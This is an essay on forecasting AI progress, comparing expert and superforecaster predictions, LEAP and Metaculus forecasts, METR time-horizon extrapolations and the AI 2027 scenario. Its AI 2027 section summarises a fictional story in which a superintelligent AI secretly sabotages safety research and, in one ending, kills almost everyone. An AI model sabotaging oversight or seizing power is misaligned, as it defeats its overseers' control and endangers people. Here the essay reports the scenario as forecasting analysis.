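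| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each number in such a table is the forecast chance of a result at least as good as the real one, a well-calibrated forecaster's numbers should average about 50% over many questions, because some results will be better than expected and others worse. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have about a 4% chance of an average as low as the experts', and a 0.1% chance of one as low as the superforecasters'. The true chances are higher, because rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four results. Still, the superforecasters were clearly further off than the experts.

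One likely reason is that good geopolitical forecasters learn to expect little change, because most governments survive the year and most border disputes don't turn into wars. This habit also worked well in much of the tournament, where many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or numbers that change slowly. Individual forecasters couldn't beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. But AI benchmark scores change quickly. Superforecasters also knew less about AI than the experts did, and 80,000 Hours notes that they were wrong about the growth of training computation too. Forecasting closed a month before ChatGPT came out, which helps explain why both groups were too cautious, but not why superforecasters were more cautious than experts.

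Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Only a few of the questions were about AI, and experts were less accurate than superforecasters on other topics because they expected too much progress. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

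In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The experts' AI forecasts may have been more accurate partly because they understood AI better, and partly because people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it, an expectation that happened to be right this time.

The institute had also hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust, but participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

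### A permanent panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which sends the same people new questions every month. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the experts were 119 people in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

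AI Impacts invites anyone who has published at certain conferences, while LEAP looks for people whom a government might consult, such as highly cited scientists and researchers at prominent think tanks. When Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) described the project in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, about 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on LEAP's lists had taken part. They reweighted the answers to match the people they had set out to recruit, and their main results stayed the same.

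Most questions ask for a number that someone will later publish, such as the best AI score on a test by the end of 2030. The institute states in advance how it will settle each question. Panelists give the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles of their forecast. The institute pays them partly according to accuracy, using scoring rules under which, as with the Brier score, they gain nothing by exaggerating. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

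The four kinds of experts gave similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between them, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance. This goes against the common belief that economists are skeptical of AI and people in the industry are enthusiastic. But only 20 of the industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the panel is weak evidence about what staff at the leading companies expect.

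### The forecast for AGI

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panelists about AGI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), this meant a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, in all sectors, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. Human performance in 2025 sets the standard.
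- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

An AI that could do any desk job would qualify even if it couldn't clean a kitchen and cost four times as much as a person. It would not qualify if it failed to outperform trial lawyers, even if it outperformed nearly all other professionals, assuming trial lawyers' work counts as mainly non-physical.

No official statistic will show that AGI exists, so the institute asked for the chance that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that it does. The median expert said 80%. The institute then asked when this would happen if it happened at all, and the median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

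People could easily take 2050 for the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. But it applies only to the 80% of cases in which the panel agrees by 2100 that AGI exists. The overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%:

| By the end of | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. For superforecasters, the chance is about 40% by 2047. These figures are approximate because each is the product of the medians of two sets of answers, instead of a combination of each person's two answers.

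The AI researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 expected HLMI by 2042, although HLMI includes physical work and must do the work more cheaply than people. LEAP's standard is higher in another way, since the AI must outperform the top 10% of professionals on most of their tasks. The wording may matter as much, because AI Impacts got much later dates when it asked about every occupation instead of every task, and LEAP asked about occupations. A majority of LEAP's panel might also take some years to agree that AGI had arrived.

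### A forecast of other people's opinions

A more troublesome question in LEAP's first survey described three possible states of AI in 2030, resulting from slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself. Murphy and colleagues initially reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match this scenario, and a 28% chance for the slow one.

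But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, not how likely each scenario was. Suppose one expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress and expects the whole panel to recognize it if it comes. Another is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Both would answer 23%. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* compared the mistake to reading a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote as a 55% chance of winning the election.

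The institute corrected its report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. But the correction can't show what each expert meant. The scenario descriptions filled several pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted to answering with a probability instead.

Critics also thought the slow scenario assumed too much progress to be the slowest option. In it, AI does about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. An expert who expected AI to stall completely could only choose this scenario. The institute replied that panelists were to pick the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. Even so, calling that much progress slow may have influenced what people considered normal.

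The institute asked about opinions so that it could score the answers. In 2030 people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, but the institute can count how many panelists say it was. The AGI question also depends on the panel's later opinion, but its 80% is the probability of a majority.

### How LEAP's short-range forecasts have done

LEAP is a year and a half old, and events have already overtaken several of its forecasts. The source for many of the outcomes below is Todd, who is on the panel.

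| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030 | 75% (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May |
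| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | 60% chance (median expert) | September 2026 |

The 80% time horizon is the length of software task that an AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. That was 18 minutes short of the survey's forecast, with more than seven months left. Todd had forecast 6 hours, and judged in October that this was on track.

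The programming result deserves less weight than the others. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so each is worth almost 7 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving five. Earlier models had solved three between them, and none had solved more than one.

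The forecast for the Millennium Prize problem was worse than its good Brier score of 0.16 suggests. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected the answers in August and September 2025, and the forecast was a 60% chance that AI would succeed by the end of 2040. If the chance was the same every year, that implies only about 6% in the first year, and AI succeeded in roughly a year. A 6% forecast for the first year would have scored 0.88. The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter gave a chance above 81% by 2040, though even 81% implies only about 10% a year, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

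All these errors are in the same direction. This is partly unavoidable for the 2030 and 2040 forecasts, as it was for AI Impacts' milestones, but the 2026 forecasts had only months to run, and AI passed or nearly passed them early. Panelists did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees there hasn't been one.

Todd gives two reasons for also having been too cautious. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He had also misread test scores by looking at gains in percentage points. If a score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, the same amount of progress from 10% would take it to 20%, not 12%. Someone who looks only at percentage points will expect slow progress just before scores start to climb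 steeply.

### Forecasters who came close

At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, a website called AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI's progress through the end of 2025. It got 421 answers, mostly from people early in their careers who followed AI closely, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI analyzed the results. On AI benchmarks, the median forecast did well:

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
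|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Some of these forecasts were easier than they look. OpenAI's o3 had already raised the record to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-Bench Verified, but the survey didn't show the new scores until several weeks after it opened. A forecaster who knew about o3 had to predict a rise of 17 points on FrontierMath instead of 39.

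AI Digest's readers still made a much better forecast than LEAP's panel. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The readers, answering months earlier, had expected a higher score by the end of 2025.

One might think that they did well simply because they were enthusiasts in a year of fast progress. If so, the most enthusiastic among them should have done best. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 did give higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but they were no more accurate, and if anything slightly less so. It probably helped more that they knew the latest results and had to look only one year ahead. (Cotra, who had made the forecast based on the brain, came third.)

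The same people were less accurate about events outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

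The forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in three areas. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasters' average Brier score on these questions was 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

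Anyone can extrapolate from published benchmark scores, but the effects of AI on people and companies depend on many other things. A good record of forecasting benchmark scores is therefore limited evidence that someone can predict when AI will do everyone's work.

### Metaculus

Metaculus has been asking its users since August 2020 when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". The system must meet four conditions, which Longterm Wiki summarizes, and a single piece of software must meet all of them:

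- It passes a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions and can send images and audio as well as text.
- It has general robotic abilities, enough to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions.
- It scores highly on MMLU, one of the tests in the 2022 tournament.
- It scores highly on APPS, a set of programming problems.

The last two are tests from around 2020 and are no longer much of an obstacle. The date now depends mainly on the robot, the Turing test, and someone making the effort to combine everything in one system and test it.

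In 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was about fifty years away. A copy of the page from early 2025 shows a median of April 2030. By February 2026 the median had moved later, to 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. In the second half of 2026 it was November 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters, with a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036.

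The forecast's long fall suggests that these forecasters, like the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys, were slow to take in the evidence. Since 2025 it has moved both ways, as it should if they have caught up, but two changes of direction don't prove that they have.

Metaculus's median is almost thirty years earlier than the overall date implied by LEAP's experts, even though only Metaculus requires a robot. The definitions explain part of the gap, because a system could pass all four Metaculus tests and still be bad at many office jobs, whereas LEAP requires it to beat nearly everyone in all of them. The participants also differ. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so its AGI question probably attracts people unusually interested in AI, while LEAP invites and pays its experts.

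Good forecasters have disagreed widely even under the same definition. In 2022, 33 superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a 25% chance that a system would meet the Metaculus conditions by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters who follow AI much more closely, put the chance at about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, and Samotsvety's own 2022 forecast was for a considerably later date. Both groups had earned their reputations by forecasting political and other near-term events.

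## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

Tournament forecasters weigh many kinds of evidence and rarely publish a formula. Since 2025, many people have used the simpler method of extending the trend in a single number, the time horizon. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who said that METR's time-horizon chart was many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal.

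### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

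1. Skilled people with about five years' experience attempt the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated it instead.
2. An AI model attempts each task about eight times. An attempt succeeds if it does as well as a competent person.
3. A logistic curve relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

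The curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, β is 0.86, and a model with a one-hour horizon has these chances:

| Length of task | Chance of success |
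|---|---|
| 17 seconds | 99% |
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 5 hours | 20% |

The top row comes only from the formula. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person an hour. When the AI succeeds, it is usually several times faster. Its 50% success rate is an average, and its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

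Marcus objected in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025) that the time a task takes people is a poor measure of how hard it is for a machine. On average it works fairly well. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in models' success rates. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes the progress of 2023 and 2024 look faster than it was, because much of it was on tasks shorter than 30 minutes. The same effect can't explain the growth since then, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes.

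### From a trend to a date

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR first published its chart in March 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons showed that they doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year.

On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. At the old rate, the horizon would have been about seven hours by then.

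A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year. To get from 27 hours to 2,000, the horizon has to grow 74-fold, or double 6.2 times. That would take about 22 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and about 43 months if each takes seven.

| Target | Doublings from 27 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week (40 hours) | 0.6 | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| Work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | Mid-2028 |
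| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Work-year at 80% success | 8.5 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |

The last row assumes that the 80% horizon is still five times shorter than the 50% horizon.

Extrapolation has a decent but short record. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to tasks that take a person a month of work, and estimated that AI would reach them in mid-2029, or around 2027 if they used only models released since 2024. The faster trend has been more accurate so far. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster revisits an early-2026 prediction that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The prediction looked much too low when a new model soon reached about 12 hours, but the longest horizon in November was 27 hours, close to the predicted 24.

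Predicting the horizon is easier than predicting human-level AI. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained that readers had taken METR's first chart to mean that AGI was five years away, when it said little about AGI. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends the trend to a 2,000-hour work-year, also presents its dates as an extrapolation and not as a forecast of when AI will replace existing software products. For the date in the table to be the date of human-level AI, all of this has to be true:

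- METR's figure for the horizon is about right, even though it has few long tasks to measure with.
- AI does about as well at other work as at software tasks that a computer can score.
- An AI that completes half of all year-long tasks can do nearly everything people do.
- The horizon keeps doubling at about the same rate.

### Too few long tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision published in January, used 228 tasks. Only 31 of them took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, so its estimates for the best models were imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The 27-hour estimate comes from a set to which METR has since added much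 longer tasks.

Long tasks are rare in benchmarks because timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take over 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars. With year-long tasks, the same exercise would take 100 person-years. Even if everyone worked at the same time, the results would take a year, and the horizon would grow tenfold in that time at the present rate. Nobody is likely to measure a one-year horizon directly before AI has reached it.

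The human times are also less certain than they look. On the longer tasks in the 2025 paper, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR averages only the successes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking the failures into account raises the horizons by 28–47%, and that a systematic error as large as the differences between testers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

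An error in the current horizon changes the extrapolated date relatively little. If the true horizon were 2.3 times shorter, it would reach a work-year 1.2 doublings later, or about four months at the present rate. Even a tenfold error would add only a year. The starting year chosen for the trend matters more. In METR's January data, the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, a 27-hour horizon would reach a work-year in 40, 27 and 18 months respectively.

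An error that grows with task length would distort the extrapolation more. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, the recorded times for long tasks are too short and the true growth is faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

### Software tasks and other work

METR gives its tasks to people who have never seen the code, but in real jobs people mostly work on projects they already know. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. AI's success rate was consistent with the contractors' times. At that ratio, a 27-hour horizon corresponds to work that takes an experienced employee between 1.5 and 5.5 hours.

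Real work is also messier: it often involves other people, scarce resources, or mistakes that are hard to undo, and few of METR's tasks do. For this reason, and because he considers the sample of human testers small and biased, Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. I think that goes too far. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved about as fast on both. Still, a computer could score even the messiest of these tasks, so the results don't show how fast AI improves at work that only a person can judge.

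The limited evidence on such work suggests that AI is improving from a low level. METR's staff rated the newest models' designs for tests of AI as borderline acceptable, up from clearly unacceptable a year ago, according to Newsroom America. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found that horizons grew exponentially there too, but their lengths differed greatly between fields. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some occupation is a hundredth as long as in software, it is 6.6 doublings behind, or two years at the present rate and nearly four at the old one.

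The present rate may not apply to those occupations. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies train models for this work with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and a computer rewards the correct ones. This is much harder to do for teaching or management. A forecaster could therefore reasonably use a doubling time of 3.6 months for software and one closer to seven months for other desk work. The chart does not forecast physical work such as roof repair.

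### OpenAI's research tasks and Naam's objection

Data from inside AI companies now offer a more direct test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in its November 2026 update, gives the share of research tasks that AI agents completed without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rate depended heavily on the kind of work. In October they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. In OpenAI's earlier data, which ran through July, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

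In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses such data to argue that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted upward for ambiguous or impossible tasks. He compares these figures with horizons inferred from Epoch AI's index of general AI ability, in which five points correspond to about one doubling of the horizon. The inferred horizons are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

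Part of this gap comes from the contractors' unfamiliarity with the code. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so a task that takes one of them 16 minutes might take a newcomer one to five hours. Naam accepts that people expected a gap of up to tenfold for this reason. If the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, as in METR's experiment, a gap of about two- to sevenfold remains. The benchmark figures are also extrapolations. The longest 80% horizon METR had measured by May was between three and four hours, or 12 to 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, though companies have released better models since.

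If the gap stayed constant at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, real work would lag behind the chart by only a year and a half at the present rate. Naam recognizes this, and his more important claim is that the gap is widening. From June to October, the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly than predicted in the charts.

OpenAI's percentages partly support him. If each range in the table above is treated as a single length near its middle, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, slower than METR's current rate but faster than the old one. On the same curves, the 80% horizon barely grows, from 13 minutes to 16. This is a rough calculation from two data points for each month, and the 80% figures are far outside the range of the data. But it suggests that agents have learned to finish many more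 long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. If so, how fast they appear to be improving depends heavily on which success rate is used.

If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own tasks doubles every five months, it would reach a work-year in late 2030, two years later than on METR's chart. Growth could be faster than the percentages show, because researchers choose which tasks to give agents and may give better agents harder ones. Growth could also be slower in other professions, since AI research is largely programming.

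### Is a work-year enough?

Kwa and colleagues chose a work-month as their milestone partly because new employees begin to be useful after about that long. An AI that can do a month-long task might be able to learn its way around a company as a new hire does. They also point out that an AI able to do everything people do could have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. A hyperbolic curve does reach infinity at a definite date, but it fitted METR's data up to March 2025 much worse than an exponential one.

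For many jobs, though, reliability matters more than length. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as one-hour work, and much desk work consists of short, separate tasks like these. An accounts clerk has to get nearly every invoice right, but doesn't need to complete a year-long project. With β at 0.86, a model with a 27-hour horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about eight minutes. This may be one reason why AI that can do days of programming has not yet replaced many office workers. If the curve kept its shape, a model with a 2,000-hour horizon would be 99% reliable on tasks of nearly ten hours. That would probably be enough for a large share of desk jobs, if the horizon in those jobs was anywhere near as long as in software.

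The horizon also leaves out cost, and HLMI has to be cheaper than human workers. METR has proposed a second measure that accounts for cost, the expenditure horizon, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR measured expenditure horizons on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost around $2,500, mostly for ideas that didn't work. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. The best two achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, and the expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. A computer can score this contest perfectly, so the models' difficulty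 wasn't with checking answers. The project's maintainer found many of their ideas unoriginal. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, both from 2025, made no real progress. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, were newer, so later models may do better still.

### Whether the trend will bend

The trend has already steepened once, around 2024. *METR time horizons*, written after the January revision, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold, and predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been using only a small part of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that part very quickly for a while. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as their total computing power. As of November 2026, METR's figures still show tenfold growth.

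If the slowdown comes at the end of 2027 and the doubling time returns to seven months, the horizon will reach a work-year in mid-2029 instead of autumn 2028. A slowdown in total computing power, which would probably come later, could delay it further. But AI also contributes to research, and METR thinks its contribution is already large at Anthropic. If that contribution keeps growing, each doubling could take less time than the last.

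## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

AI can help with AI research, so better AI may speed up AI progress. In April 2025, five forecasters published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario built on this idea. It describes how AI might go from unreliable assistants to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than the best people at every cognitive task.

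The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. In August 2021 he published a similar scenario about the years to 2026. He got many things wrong but foresaw US limits on exports of AI chips, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason in writing before they answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the earlier scenario as reading like a slightly garbled history of the period, though Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, also co-wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean.

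### The story and its date

The scenario follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In 2025 its AI agents bungle errands but save programmers hours of work. By early 2026 they speed up the company's progress on AI software by a factor of 1.5. In early 2027 they can do nearly all of its coding, and China steals its best model. Within about a year of automating coding, OpenBrain has a superintelligence whose goals differ from what its makers intended.

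Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the race continues, AIs build robots and factories in 2028, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, changes how it builds AI, and keeps control, partly by luck. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had tried to write a good ending that depended less on luck, but couldn't make one realistic.

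The psychologist Gary Marcus called the story "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. A story this detailed is very likely to be wrong somewhere. If it contains twenty independent details, each 90% likely, the chance that all of them are right is 12%. Lifland accepts this, and thinks the AIs' goals in the story were perhaps 10–20% likely. But he thinks a scenario can also be too tame. If a shocking event has a 3% chance of happening each month, an author who always chooses the likelier outcome will never include it, although the chance of it happening at least once in five years is 84%.

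The authors wanted readers to take the overall pace more seriously than the details. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for superhuman AI to arrive, but many readers mistook it for their median, the year by which they thought its arrival as likely as not. Their medians were later. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By AGI they mean what they now call Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches or beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

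The most likely year in a forecast often comes before the median, because the range of possible dates extends further on the late side. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and a little less in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the total probability does not reach 50% until 2030.

### How AI would speed up its own development

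AI 2027 describes three stages. AI first takes over coding, so researchers can test more ideas. It then takes over the rest of AI research, including choosing which experiments are worth running, a skill the scenario calls "research taste". Finally, the automated researchers build AI that is better at research, which builds better AI in turn, and the cycle repeats.

A gain in the first stage shrinks considerably before it affects overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but AI progress only about 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research labor, and improving algorithms also takes computing power for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60–80% of overall progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data. For example, if algorithms improve 1.25 times as fast and make up 70% of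 progress, overall progress is 0.7 × 1.25 + 0.3, or about 1.18 times as fast.

Computing power could also limit the later stages, because a million automated researchers would achieve little if they had to wait for chips to run their experiments. *AI 2027* responds, in a passage from Alexander's blog, that about half of AI's progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms, so if algorithms improved ten times as fast while computing power stayed fixed, overall progress would still be five times as fast. Better researchers might also learn more from each experiment. This shows that the loop doesn't need more chips for training, but it assumes the tenfold gain in algorithms, which critics doubt.

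Another objection, which Ramez Naam made in 2014, is that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If making a mind twice as capable takes four times the work, an AI twice as capable as the team that built it could design a successor only 1.4 times as capable as that team, and therefore less capable than the AI itself.

Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on a number that economists call *r*. It is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When its software becomes twice as efficient, twice as many AI researchers can run on the same chips. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one, so it takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long:

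| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long |
| 1 | The same |
| 0.5 (Naam's example) | Twice as long |

Nobody has measured *r* well. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated from past progress that it is probably somewhat above 1, with wide uncertainty. Lifland also acknowledges diminishing returns, and argues only that a very fast loop is plausible. Naam's example shows that self-improvement doesn't have to keep accelerating, but he chose the fourfold figure for illustration.

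### The first model and the medians that moved later

AI 2027 came with a model that extended the trend in METR's time horizons until AI could do all coding. The model gave 45% weight to steady exponential growth, 45% to faster growth and 10% to slower growth. In the faster version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

The pseudonymous physicist titotal objected in June 2025 that this curve reaches infinity within a few years almost regardless of where it starts. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. A horizon that starts at 15 minutes reaches a work-month after 28 months, and one that starts a million times shorter, at less than a thousandth of a second, gets there after 43. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the shape of the curve and hardly at all on what AI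 can do today, and titotal saw little evidence for that shape.

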